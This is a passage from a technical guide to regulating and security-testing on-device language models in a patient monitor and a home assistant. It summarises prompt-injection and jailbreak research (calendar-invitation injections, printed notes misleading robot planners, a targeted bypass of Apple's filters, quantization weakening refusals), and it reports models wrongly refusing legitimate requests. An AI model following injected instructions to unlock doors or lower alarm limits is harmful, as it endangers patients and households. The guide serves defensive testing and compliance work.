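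|---|---|---|
| Default | Connected lamps, most apps | Always |
| Important, Class I | Home virtual assistants, smart door locks, password managers | When harmonised standards, common specifications or a suitable certificate cover the requirements |
| Important, Class II | Firewalls, tamper-resistant processors | Not normally; it needs a notified body or a suitable certificate |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart-meter gateways | Not normally; the Commission can make a certificate compulsory |

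The home assistant belongs to Class I, which includes "smart home general purpose virtual assistants". A Commission regulation of November 2025 describes these as products that take requests in natural language and use them to reach other services or control devices in the home. Running the model locally doesn't change its class. Adding the door lock function doesn't raise the class either, because smart locks are also in Class I.

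The European standards body ETSI is drafting EN 304 631 for this category. The maker can use the standard to avoid a notified body only after the Commission cites the finished version in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a legally recognised way of showing conformity. Even then, if the maker follows only part of the standard, it needs a notified body for the remaining requirements. For a sale date soon after December 2027, it would be sensible to reserve time with a notified body now and cancel if the standard is cited in time.

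Several of the act's requirements apply well to language models, although they were not written for them. A product must protect its data, programs, settings and commands from changes that the user has not authorised. A calendar invitation that makes the assistant turn off the heating is an example of an unauthorised command. Tests with planted instructions therefore belong in the assistant's file under this act, even though the AI Act doesn't require them. The file also needs a risk assessment and a software bill of materials, which lists the product's software components.

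Most of the act applies from 11 December 2027. Duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). The act has no exception for existing designs like the one in the AI Act's transitional rule. Each unit that the maker places on the EU market from 11 December 2027 has to comply, even if an identical unit went on sale the year before.

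### How Article 12 connects the two acts

Some products fall under the Cyber Resilience Act and are also high-risk under the AI Act. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, their makers do not have to prove cybersecurity twice. A product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if the product and its maker's vulnerability handling meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements, and the EU declaration of conformity shows that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 added a matching paragraph to the AI Act.

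This shortcut has limits. A maker that has tested only passwords and network ports can't show that the product resists adversarial inputs. Under the recitals of the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a high-risk system should also consider AI-specific attacks such as data poisoning. The accuracy and robustness requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act remain separate.

Neither example device can use Article 12 at present. The monitor is outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and the home assistant is not high-risk. If the assistant's maker added a feature that infers a speaker's mood from their voice, the assistant would become high-risk on 2 December 2027, because emotion recognition is an Annex III use. Nine days later, when the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, the maker could use one set of security evidence for both acts.

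If the Cyber Resilience Act requires a notified body for an important product, Article 12 also stops this maker from avoiding one by relying on self-assessment under the AI Act. The evaluator should therefore check the assessment route under both acts before assuming that a single declaration is enough.

### Radio equipment rules until December 2027

Until the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, the home assistant's main cybersecurity requirements come from the Radio Equipment Directive. Since August 2025, a delegated regulation under the directive has required many internet-connected radio products to protect networks, personal data and privacy. Products that handle money must also protect against fraud. The regulation exempts medical devices, so it does not apply to the monitor, even though the monitor has Wi-Fi.

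The EN 18031 standards describe how to meet the requirements. Part 1 covers network protection and Part 2 covers personal data, and both apply to the assistant. Part 3, on fraud, would apply if the assistant could transfer money. An assessor uses decision trees to determine which mechanisms a product needs, such as access control, secure updates and secure storage. The assessor then checks that these mechanisms are present and work.

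The maker can do its own assessment of the assistant if it follows the cited standards in full. The exceptions include products that let users go without a password. The Commission withheld the presumption of conformity for these, so an assistant with an optional password may need assessment by a notified body. A maker might be tempted to make the password optional on a speaker for a shared living room.

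EN 18031 has no test for prompt injection. An evaluator could find that the assistant's updates, network connections and stored recordings are all secure, but that a stranger's calendar invitation can still change the heating. The maker should keep the results of both the EN 18031 tests and the prompt injection tests, because the prompt injection results will be useful under the Cyber Resilience Act.

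### Medical devices in the EU

Whatever happens with the AI Act, the monitor's maker needs acceptance under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which classifies devices by risk. If changes in the vital signs it tracks could mean immediate danger, a monitor normally falls into Class IIb, the second highest. A notified body must assess devices in that class. Software that drives a device or influences its use falls into the same class as the device.

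The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical documentation. For Class IIb devices, it may review the documents of one representative product in a group, so a review of a similar product could cover the monitor. The maker should ask the notified body whether it will treat a monitor with a language model as part of an existing group. If the other products in the group have no language model, reviewing their documents would reveal little about how this monitor fails.

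The cybersecurity requirements are short and general. The maker must develop software, including its information security, according to the state of the art, and protect the device as far as possible from unauthorised access that could stop it working as intended. The maker must also tell hospitals what network and security measures they need. MDCG 2019-16, the EU guidance on medical device cybersecurity, explains how these duties fit into risk management.

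A maker could satisfy the access requirement and still leave the monitor open to a planted instruction. If a patient types one into the hospital's admission form and the monitor reads it, nobody has gained unauthorised access. The hazard still belongs in the risk file because a misleading summary can hurt a patient. The evaluator should therefore describe the clinical harm before the attack, which also makes it easier for a notified body to see where the result fits.

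### What the FDA expects

In the United States, Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA counts a device as able to connect even if the connection would be indirect or unintended, for instance through a USB port. Running a language model offline therefore doesn't by itself exempt a device.

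A submission for a cyber device must include three things:

- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale, including a procedure for outsiders to report them
- evidence of processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, including processes for releasing updates
- a software bill of materials that covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components.

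The FDA's guidance on premarket cybersecurity, revised to cover Section 524B, recommends a threat model for the whole medical device system, from the supply chain to decommissioning. It says makers should assume that a hospital's network is hostile and that an attacker can alter, drop or replay its traffic. For the monitor, the scoping-stage assumption that only staff can edit notes therefore needs evidence.

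The guidance also calls for several views of the system's architecture, including one that shows how an attack could harm multiple patients. This view suits on-device models well because an attack developed on one monitor can be reused on others. The evaluator should show the path from one monitor to the others, even if the first step requires physical access.

FDA reviewers expect testing to show that the security requirements work and that each mitigation in the threat model is effective. Testers should also look for unknown weaknesses, for example by sending malformed inputs. The penetration test report should include the testers' identity and independence, the scope, duration and methods of the testing, and the findings. It should also disclose any gaps, for example if the testers spent two days on the touchscreen and never tested the adapter file.

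The software bill of materials will normally list the monitor's inference software, including open-source parts such as llama.cpp, and how long each supplier will support it. Ordinary tools for listing software components may miss the model file, so the maker should add the base model, the adapter and the prompt template by name and hash. Otherwise, a reviewer could see a complete list of software without learning which model produced the test results.

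In January 2025 the FDA also published draft guidance on devices with AI functions. Its examples of AI threats include data poisoning, model theft, model evasion and data leakage, which overlap with the attacks in Article 15(5) of the AI Act. The maker can therefore plan one set of tests for the US and EU markets. In most cases the FDA examines the evidence itself. For this kind of monitor, the maker usually files a 510(k) submission to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market.

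### Vehicles

The carmaker, rather than the supplier of an in-car assistant, is responsible for obtaining approval under UN Regulation 155. It first needs a certificate for its cybersecurity management system, valid for up to three years, and then approval for each vehicle type from a national authority. The authority, often with help from a technical testing service, checks that the carmaker has identified the risks, put protections in place and tested them. In the EU the regulation has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Carmakers can choose their engineering method, and they commonly use the standard ISO/SAE 21434, which sets out how to find threats, rate their impact and judge how feasible an attack is. The supplier of a language model should therefore deliver its test results in a form that fits the carmaker's threat analysis, with particular attention to any connection between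 the assistant and the vehicle's controls. Article 15 of the AI Act does not apply directly to vehicles, because they are listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I.

### A monitor that summarises and one that sets alarm limits

The monitor needs assessment by a notified body in either case, so it meets the second condition for the high-risk class. The model is not sold separately, so under the Commission's draft guidelines it is unlikely to count as a product in its own right. The monitor's status under the AI Act therefore depends on whether the model is a safety component.

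A model that sets alarm limits is a safety component, because the alarms warn nurses of danger and a wrong limit can keep an alarm silent when a patient deteriorates. Having a nurse confirm the model's proposals reduces the risk but probably doesn't change the classification. The definition also covers components whose failure would endanger someone, and a nurse may still confirm a bad proposal. The maker has to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 August 2028, unless the transitional rule applies.

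The version that only summarises is harder to classify. Its maker could argue that the summary is a convenience, because the alarms work independently of the model, the readings remain on screen and nurses have always had to read them. The July 2026 amendment supports this argument, since it excludes AI that gives only non-safety-related user assistance.

The argument is weaker if nurses act on the summaries. The European Commission's draft guidelines count incorrect outputs, including false negatives, as failures. They describe a system as endangering people if it prevents a protective response, although the danger must be more than theoretical. On a busy ward, a summary that omits a falling oxygen level could prevent such a response, especially if the fall is too gradual to trigger an alarm.

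The evaluator can supply much of the evidence for this decision:

- How often does the summary leave out a dangerous reading, with and without planted instructions?
- Does the ordinary alarm still sound in each of those cases?
- Can the nurse see the original readings without opening another screen?
- What do the instructions and advertising tell nurses to use the summary for?

The answer to the last question can override the answers to the other three. A maker can't call the summary a convenience in its technical file and then advertise it as a way to spot deteriorating patients early, because under the draft guidelines, sales material counts as evidence of a system's purpose.

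For most bedside monitors, it is prudent to treat a clinical summary as high-risk. OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), which explains the EU's joint guidance on medical devices and the AI Act, reports that most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, and that being high-risk does not change a device's medical class. The maker would have a better case for avoiding the high-risk class if the model only summarised meal preferences and visiting times.

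Removing the alarm-limit tool may reduce the maker's legal duties as well as the attack surface, but it doesn't guarantee a lower classification. In the United States, both versions go through the same FDA process, but the version with the tool needs additional evidence that an attacker cannot use a proposal to harm a patient.

### Do the overlapping rules make devices safer?

Device makers reasonably object to having to comply with both the AI Act and medical device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), the industry association MedTech Europe regrets that industrial AI obtained an exemption while medical devices remain under both regimes. It had wanted a single route, with the AI requirements inside medical device law. A small company may have to describe one planted-instruction test in two risk files, under different terms, and pay experts to check both. This extra work doesn't uncover new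 vulnerabilities, and delay can keep a more secure model out of hospitals.

The home assistant's maker has a similar complaint. If it launches the device in mid-2027, it must show conformity with the radio equipment rules, and then with the Cyber Resilience Act for units it places on the market a few months later. It can reuse much of the technical evidence, but may have to engage a notified body under each law.

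Supporters of the AI rules reply that general product laws miss some of the risks. Medical Device Network quotes a researcher who considers the AI Act's human oversight requirements necessary for medical devices and warns against leaving the new duties in a "prolonged hiatus". The TÜV-Verband fears that the governments' position on the medical device revision would reduce independent checks and weaken AI safety requirements. Its members earn money from such checks, and MedTech Europe's members would save money by avoiding duplicate ones.

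The two sides disagree mostly about which law should contain the requirements and who should check them. MedTech Europe itself warned in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* against removing AI-specific duties in the name of simplification.

For security, the content of the requirements matters more than which law contains them. AI-specific duties can add something useful, as in the case of the monitor, where a planted instruction can succeed without the unauthorised access that medical device law mentions. Documenting the same test twice adds very little. Until the Commission limits the overlap, a maker can keep one set of test records with an index linking each result to the relevant requirement of each law. The table shows what this index would need to cover for the two examples, with an in-car assistant for comparison.

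| Device | Law | Who judges the evidence | Main evidence | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, either version, EU | Medical Device Regulation | Notified body | Quality system, risk file, clinical evidence and security tests | Applies now |
| Monitor that sets alarm limits, EU | AI Act, high-risk through Annex I | Notified body with AI competence | Article 15(5) tests and the other high-risk documentation | 2 August 2028 |
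| Monitor that only summarises, EU | AI Act, if failure could endanger patients | The maker classifies it first; the notified body or an authority may disagree | Failure analysis, missed-reading tests, instructions and advertising | 2 August 2028 |
| Monitor, either version, US | Section 524B | FDA | Threat model, penetration test report, software bill of materials and update plan | Applies now |
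| Home assistant, EU | Radio Equipment Directive | The maker, if the cited EN 18031 standards fully cover it; otherwise a notified body | Results under EN 18031 Parts 1 and 2 | Until 11 December 2027 |
| Home assistant, EU | Cyber Resilience Act, important Class I | The maker, if a cited standard or suitable certificate covers the requirements; otherwise a notified body | Risk assessment, security tests and software bill of materials | 11 December 2027 |
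| In-car assistant, EU | UN Regulation 155 | National approval authority, often with a technical service | The carmaker's management system certificate, threat analysis and vehicle tests | Applies now |

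## Testing for prompt injection and jailbreaks

In the monitor's threat table, outside writers and users can attack through text that the model reads, using prompt injection or jailbreaks. An evaluator should score the two methods separately, because a model can resist one much better than the other.

### Why training does not remove prompt injection

A language model has no built-in barrier between instructions and data, so training can only make it less likely to follow instructions that appear in data. Training relies on examples, and an attacker can keep searching for wording that the examples did not cover.

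*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes retraining three vulnerable small models against a changing pool of attack prompts. The average success rate over 12 attack methods fell from 58% to 10%, and the method that supplied the training attacks stopped working altogether. However, an attack that starts with harmless questions and builds up over several turns worked about as well as before.

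Devices also have to act on some of the text they read. In one trial in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026), a user asked a robot arm to put a toy in a box, unaware that a handwritten note warned of wet paint. The GPT-4o model controlling the arm ignored the note and moved the toy. In another trial, words in a nearby artwork led the model to raise a false alert and refuse a legitimate request. Training the model to ignore all text in view would prevent the second error but not the first.

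The same problem affects most agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 78 papers, points out that agents often have to follow configuration files or conditions they come across while working. A monitor that ignored everything in a patient's notes could not summarise them.

### Which attack matters more on each device

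In a direct prompt injection, the person using the model types or speaks instructions that divert it from its intended use. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions are in data that the model reads later. Either kind can be a jailbreak if it seeks output the model should refuse, for example when a visitor types false instructions on the monitor's touchscreen to get treatment advice.

Indirect injection is a more serious threat to the monitor than jailbreaking because it can be harder to notice. A nurse can see that something is wrong if the model writes something offensive, but if text on a scanned medication label leads the model to leave out a low oxygen reading, the summary may look normal. The most harmful jailbreak would produce treatment advice, because someone might follow it. Wang and colleagues found that small models resisted jailbreaks about health better than jailbreaks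 on most other topics, with an average success rate below 30%. The monitor's maker can't rely on that figure because it has tuned its model on clinical notes.

An attacker gains little by jailbreaking the home assistant, since its model is public and they could jailbreak their own copy. A jailbreak would mainly harm other people in the household, such as a child who gets dangerous instructions. An injected instruction, however, could unlock the front door. For both devices, the evaluator should spend most of the testing time on injection and run a standard set of jailbreaks on the build that ships.

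### How hostile text reaches the model

The table lists the main routes, including some that exist only if the maker adds a feature.

| Route | Patient monitor | Home assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Only if the maker adds voice control | A visitor, a television or someone outside a window |
| Camera and scanned text | Medication labels and letters scanned into the record | Only if the maker adds a camera |
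| Names broadcast by nearby devices | The name of a wireless sensor | The name of a Bluetooth speaker or Wi-Fi network |
| Documents | Notes and admission forms | Only if it can open shared files |
| Messages | Only if it displays messages from staff | Calendar invitations |
| Output of other components | Error messages from the record server | Descriptions and results of tools made by other companies |

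To find routes missing from such a table, the evaluator can record the complete text the model receives during each function and work out who could have written each part. Anyone nearby can choose the name of their own device, and that name becomes part of the model's input if the software includes it. Device names are easy to overlook because engineers think of them as labels.

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) demonstrated attacks on Google's Gemini assistants using instructions hidden in calendar invitations and email subjects. When the victim asked about upcoming meetings or new emails, the assistant read the instructions and could then misuse its permissions to affect physical as well as digital property. The home assistant reads out calendar entries, so it is open to the same kind of attack.

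Phone assistants that operate other apps can pick up instructions from the screen. *Not an A11y* (2026) explains that such agents on Android reread the screen before each action, so hostile text can enter the model's input at each step.

Hostile text can also come from inside the system. *FuncPoison* (2025) planted instructions in the descriptions of functions that several models shared in an automated driving system. The functions' output then acted as instructions to other models. The home assistant's maker creates a similar route for hostile text if it lets accessory companies write their own tool descriptions.

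### Demonstrations on robots and vehicles

*Devil in the Lens* (2026) notes that people with smart glasses tend to ask about what is in front of them, so an attacker using the camera route can put up plausible text in advance without knowing exactly what the user will ask. The monitor's task is even more predictable, because it always summarises the notes.

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, placed printed notes on a robot arm's worktable. They gave photographs of the table to three vision-language models and asked each to plan a simple sorting task. They tested 20 attack notes and one harmless note in three layouts with three versions of the command, and repeated each combination ten times per model, for 5,670 trials in total. The attacks succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5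 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never produced an attacker's intended result.

Notes that imitated an operator, a system message or a safety rule succeeded in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. Notes worded like ordinary labels never succeeded. Both models were most vulnerable when the command spelled out the sorting rule, apparently because some of the notes could then replace that rule.

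These trials used still photographs, but text can also mislead a moving vehicle. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% against a camera-equipped ground vehicle, despite motion blur and changes in distance, lighting and text angle.

In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) simulated a team of household robots in a kitchen. They used text attacks to try to make the robots break objects or put a knife in a microwave. Text aimed at one robot could affect the others because a single model call planned for the whole team. Giving each robot its own call made the attacks less successful but did not stop them. The researchers inserted the text directly into the model's input, so they treat their results as an upper limit for attacks that rely on a camera reading a sign.

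A vehicle assistant can take the wrong action even when nobody is attacking it. In *From Intent to Action*, Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five models written versions of 202 spoken requests, along with details of the speaker and the vehicle. The models had to decide whether to carry out each request, refuse it, ask for confirmation or respond in some other way. Llama 3.2 3B, which is the same size as the model in the example devices, chose correctly 40.1% of the time. It approved 6 of the 161 requests that it should not have carried out immediately, and refused 17 of the 41 that it should have. The larger Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 61.4% of the time but wrongly approved 22 requests. An evaluator who doesn't first measure such errors without an attack could mistake them for successful attacks.

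The robot demonstrations show that these attack routes can work. However, most of the models tested are either larger than those on embedded devices or of undisclosed size, so a device maker can't use the reported success rates to predict how often attacks will succeed on its own product.

### Published tests of small models

*Beyond the Tip of Efficiency* (Yi, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models of up to about 4 billion parameters, using plain harmful requests from five public collections and harmful requests disguised with five jailbreak methods. Most models refused at least roughly 90% of the plain requests, although TinyLlama complied with 63.8%. The disguised requests were usually much more effective. For example, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 complied with 0.8% of plain requests but 50.4% of disguised ones.

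Wang and colleagues tested 59 models of up to 5 billion parameters with 70 harmful questions and 12 attack methods, counting plain requests as one method. For 61.0% of the models, attacks succeeded more than 40% of the time on average. More than a third of the models complied with over half of the plain requests. The table compares the two studies on five models both teams tested.

| Model | Plain requests, Yi | Plain requests, Wang | Average of jailbreaks, Yi | Average of all 12 methods, Wang |
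|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.7% | 27.1% | 23.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 7.9% | 12.9% | 34.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.8% | 14.3% | 50.4% | 43.2% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.4% | 20.0% | 29.8% | 36.1% |

The results for plain requests differ by a factor of ten or more for some models. The teams used different questions and judge models, which probably explains much of the gap. A device maker should therefore compare its own builds under one fixed test rather than rely on a published rate for its model.

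Among small models, larger ones aren't necessarily safer. Yi and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models were better at refusing plain harmful requests but more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues found almost no relationship between model size and average attack success. More capable models did worse against some long or gradual attacks, probably because they could follow the prompts.

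A model can also seem to resist an attack because it fails to interpret the prompt. TinyLlama complied with most plain requests, but with only 8.9% of those in which a key word was drawn in ASCII art. Yi and colleagues found that the weakest models often answered such attacks with irrelevant phrases. A manufacturer that replaces such a model with a more capable one could lose this apparent protection. Wang and colleagues found that some successful jailbreaks are also less harmful than they look, because weak models just repeated generic statements.

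The results for newer models are mixed. The 12 attack methods succeeded 27.5% of the time on average against Phi-4-mini, the model in FEV's in-car system. The attack that builds up over several turns succeeded 54.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues tested the public model without any safeguards the car adds.

*Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters against 94 injection prompts each. The prompts succeeded 71.3% of the time with Qwen3 1.7B, 62.8% with Gemma 3 1B, 34.0% with the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and 30.9% with Llama 3.2 1B. The study recorded no successful injections against the other six models. However, two of them, Phi-3 and Mistral 7B, often returned nothing, and the study counted empty replies as safe. An empty reply may still be a failure for the device's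 user, such as a nurse who needs a summary.

In the same study, the models ranked very differently on 73 jailbreak prompts. Llama 3.2 3B had resisted all 94 injection prompts but failed on 36 of the jailbreaks. The researchers tested only six models because the others were too unstable, and many runs timed out. Gemma 3 1B failed on 49 prompts, which is 67% of all 73 but 92% of the 53 that finished. Qwen3 4B had no failures, but it completed no answers, so its score doesn't measure its security. The researchers sent all these prompts directly to the models, so the results don't show how the models would treat instructions hidden in a document.

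Test results for Apple's on-device model depended on the type of attack. *A First Look*, by the security company CyCraft, reports results for a beta version from June 2025. The model and its filters blocked 70.4% of 196 attempts to override the system prompt and scored 99.5% for resisting jailbreaks. CyCraft then used another model to revise 50 harmful requests in response to the Apple model's answers, and in 13 cases obtained technical details that an attacker might find useful.

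Researchers at the security conference organiser RSAC later designed an attack for Apple's system that combined an injection technique with a way of disguising text from the filters. According to RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, it succeeded 76% of the time on 100 random prompts. The researchers reported the attack in October 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The two tests had different aims and may have covered different versions, but a near-perfect score on standard jailbreaks did not rule out a successful targeted attack.

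### Defences that fit on a device

The defence that uses the fewest resources is to mark data as data and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. This adds a few tokens and no memory. Samarakoon and colleagues told their models to ignore instructions in the scene, which cut attack success from 27.0% to 6.7% with GPT-4o and from 29.4% to 0.3% with Gemini. Smaller models may benefit less. In tests by Wang and colleagues, safety reminders lowered attack success rates by at most 16% and slightly raised them for one family of weak models. CyCraft found that capitalising key words in the rules increased the share of blocked injections from 70.4% to 76.0%.

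A filter can check text before the model reads it. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small model trained for this job, roughly halved the success of most attacks in Wang and colleagues' tests. It reduced the success of one attack, which combines an elaborate template with optimised text, by only 2%. Quantised to 4 bits, the filter would use a third as much memory as the monitor's main model.

Yi and colleagues had better results with the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, which cut the success rates of two jailbreak methods on four small models from 20–80% to at most 2%. But this filter needs about 4 GB of memory at 4-bit precision, more than the model it would protect. The researchers also used Llama Guard to judge whether attacks had succeeded, so the same mistakes could have affected the scores.

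Other filters remove or scramble suspicious text. Samarakoon and colleagues masked all the text in their photographs, and none of 5,400 attacks succeeded. They note that a device that has to read medication labels could not use this method. Wang and colleagues split words into different tokens, which lowered the average success rate of most attacks to about 20%. But in one case this led a model to misread "identity theft" as something harmless. On the monitor, a similar mistake could change the name of a drug.

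A second model call can review an answer or a proposed action. In the robot-arm tests, this review reduced attack success to 4.1% with GPT-4o and 2.9% with Gemini. Jaiswal and colleagues compared five defences on 74 longer prompts, and review by a second model worked best. Simple input filtering was the weakest, with attacks succeeding about 42% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. They did not run these prompts without a defence, so it is unclear how much each defence helped. On the monitor, a review as long as the original 200-token answer would increase the wait from 20 to 40 seconds.

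Letting a model reason for longer can also help it resist prompt injection, but this is impractical on this hardware. In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues allowed the 32-billion-parameter QwQ model up to 16,000 reasoning tokens instead of 100, and the share of injections it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. At 10 tokens per second, the monitor would need almost 27 minutes and 15% of its battery to generate 16,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made little difference to how often models refused harmful requests.

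A fixed output format limits what the model can express and has few drawbacks. If an alarm-limit proposal can contain only the name of a measurement and a number, an attacker can't use it to show the nurse a persuasive false explanation, though the number can still be wrong. In the vehicle tests, both Llama models followed the required format every time, including when they approved requests they should have refused.

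Afroze and colleagues conclude that a separate layer should check permissions and the vehicle's state before any action. On the monitor, ordinary code could reject every proposed oxygen alarm limit outside a range of 88% to 95%. An injected instruction may change the limit the model proposes, but it can't change the comparison in the code. The range has to come from protected settings, because an attacker could change it if the code read it from the patient's notes.

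A tester can check such a rule completely by trying every whole number from 0 to 100, whereas no one can try every sentence that might mislead a language model. The rule takes almost no computing time to apply, but it makes the feature less flexible. For example, some patients with chronic lung disease need a lower limit, which a nurse would have to set by hand. The rule also doesn't prevent a harmful proposal within the allowed range, or a misleading summary.

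### The test procedure

The evaluator first defines a forbidden action for each tool, precisely enough for a program to recognise it. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that an attack on a tool-using agent succeeds only if the agent calls a specific function with the correct inputs, and that producing a particular piece of text is not enough. For the home assistant, a forbidden action could be any call that unlocks a door without a resident's request.

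The forbidden action should be close to the tool's real job. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tests injections that alter the user's task slightly instead of replacing it. On the monitor, such an injection could be an instruction to change one alarm limit, which is harder to notice than an unrelated instruction. The study counts a tool attack as successful only if the tool and all the key inputs match the attacker's goal. It also runs each task without the attack and excludes errors that occur anyway. The evaluator should make the same comparison, but for safety limits it is better to accept a range of values than to require an exact match, because a proposal of 84% is just as dangerous as the 85% the attacker asked for.

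Next, the evaluator builds a separate set of attacks for each route. Inserting text directly into the model's input is fast, but it skips steps that could change the result. A scanner may misread a label, or the calendar software may cut off a long title. The evaluator can therefore run most attacks by direct insertion and repeat a sample with printed labels and real invitations.

Each set needs varied wording. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that fixed attack templates succeeded against GPT-4o-mini between 2.6% and 22.9% of the time, and that automatically optimised attacks did substantially better. Testers should know which defences the product has and adapt their attacks to them, as the RSAC researchers did. They should rephrase any attacks that a filter catches and, if the product has a permitted range, try values just inside it.

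The position of the hostile text also affects whether an attack succeeds. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) planted instructions in the results of successive tool calls. Attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 12 of 20 trials at the first call, 2 of 20 at the third and none at the fourth or fifth. A tester who planted text only in late results could have concluded that the agent was secure. Testers should also run user attacks over several turns, since some models that resist a single message comply gradually over a conversation.

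Scoring should cover what the device did as well as what the model wrote. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) judges success from the record of tool calls and the final state of the simulated environment. Nagaraja and colleagues count attempted and completed actions separately. If a model attempts many forbidden actions and the application blocks them all, the product is safe from that attack for now, but its safety depends entirely on the application.

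The evaluator should also record whether the device still completed its legitimate tasks. With the most effective template in *Learning to Inject*, GPT-4o-mini completed about 39% of these tasks, compared with 73% without an attack. The evaluator should count refusals, empty replies, timeouts and irrelevant answers in separate categories, because otherwise a device that never answers could get a perfect security score. If another model judges the responses, people should check a sample of its decisions.

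A maker may want to compare dozens of system prompts before choosing one, and a full test of each would take too long. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) estimate a model's vulnerability by comparing its answers with those of fully tested models. With 50 prompts instead of 2,622, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models with a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. They also applied it to 100 system prompts for a single 4-billion-parameter model. The method is a sensible way to narrow the options, but the final version still needs the full test.

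### A test plan for the alarm-limit tool

The plan uses simulated patients whose lower oxygen alarm limit is 90%. Clinicians first confirm that nothing in the readings or genuine notes justifies a limit below 90%. The forbidden action is any request by the model to set the limit below that value. The application's code accepts values from 88% to 95%, and a nurse must confirm each proposal.

| Test | What the tester does | What the tester records |
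|---|---|---|
| Clean records | Runs 200 patient records with no planted text | Errors that occur without an attack |
| Planted text | Adds one attack to each record, with 50 each in admission forms, scanned labels, sensor names and server messages | The model's request, the application's response and what appears on the screen |
| Adapted attacks | Tries 40 attacks developed on a copy of the model to get past the monitor's defences | The same, plus which defence failed |
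| Touchscreen | Types 40 single-message attacks as a visitor might | The same as for planted text |
| Several turns | Runs 20 conversations of five turns each, with hostile text at different points | The turn in which the forbidden request first appears |
| Application code | Calls the tool directly with every whole number from 0 to 100 | Any value outside the range that the code accepts |

The model produces 580 answers in this plan. At 200 tokens each, generating them takes just over three hours, not counting input processing, and uses slightly more energy than a full battery holds, so the monitor should run on mains power. These numbers are illustrative, because the right number of attempts depends on the pass mark. The tester should also repeat a few attacks to confirm that the monitor's answers don't vary at temperature 0.

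Suppose the model makes a forbidden request for 31 of the 200 records with planted text. It made the same request for one of those records in the clean run, so 30 of the 200, or 15%, count as successful attacks on the model. The code rejects 26 of these requests because they propose values below 88%. The other four propose 88% or 89% and reach the nurse, which is 2% of the 200 records. The report should give both percentages, because all 30 requests would reach the nurse if a later update removed the range check. The error in the clean run goes into the risk file as an ordinary fault.

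Clinicians then assess the four proposals that reached the nurse. At 88%, the alarm would still sound for a deteriorating patient, but later than it should. If that delay is unacceptable, the maker could narrow the range or use a separate model call for alarm limits that receives only the numerical readings. The tester would check the recorded input to confirm that no notes, labels or device names reach that call, then repeat the attacks. The notes could still distort the summary on the same screen, so the tester should also check whether a misleading summary makes nurses more likely to confirm a bad limit.

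## Testing the compressed model that ships

A device maker often has security results for the original 16-bit model, from its own development tests or from the model's publisher. These results do not carry over to the 4-bit build, because quantization rounds almost every weight, and small rounding errors can change an answer.

Suppose a toy model refuses a request when four weights add up to more than zero. The weights are 0.34, 0.24, −0.26 and −0.28, which add up to 0.04, so the model refuses. Quantizing them with a scale of 0.1 rounds them to 0.3, 0.2, −0.3 and −0.3, which add up to −0.1, so the model complies. No weight changed by more than 0.04, but the original sum was close enough to zero for the rounding to make it negative. A real model adds up thousands of such terms and many of the rounding errors cancel, so most answers stay much the same. The answers most likely to change are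 those to requests the original model only just refused or only just accepted.

### Why refusals might suffer more than general ability

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why compression can weaken refusals, but none is well established. According to *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025), standard methods choose the rounded weights that best reproduce the original model's numbers, without prioritising safety behaviour. A compressed model can then predict text almost as well as the original but refuse less often. In the same paper, adding a safety term to the method preserved refusals better, which fits this explanation.

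Huang and colleagues suggest that rounding errors reinforce an attacker's changes to the input as the changes pass from layer to layer, until the output flips. This is a hypothesis because their experiments measured only the final answers.

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, looked inside the models for the reason some builds fail to refuse properly. Neurons that reacted differently to harmful and harmless prompts had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons. Builds that still refused properly also showed this difference, so it does not explain why others fail.

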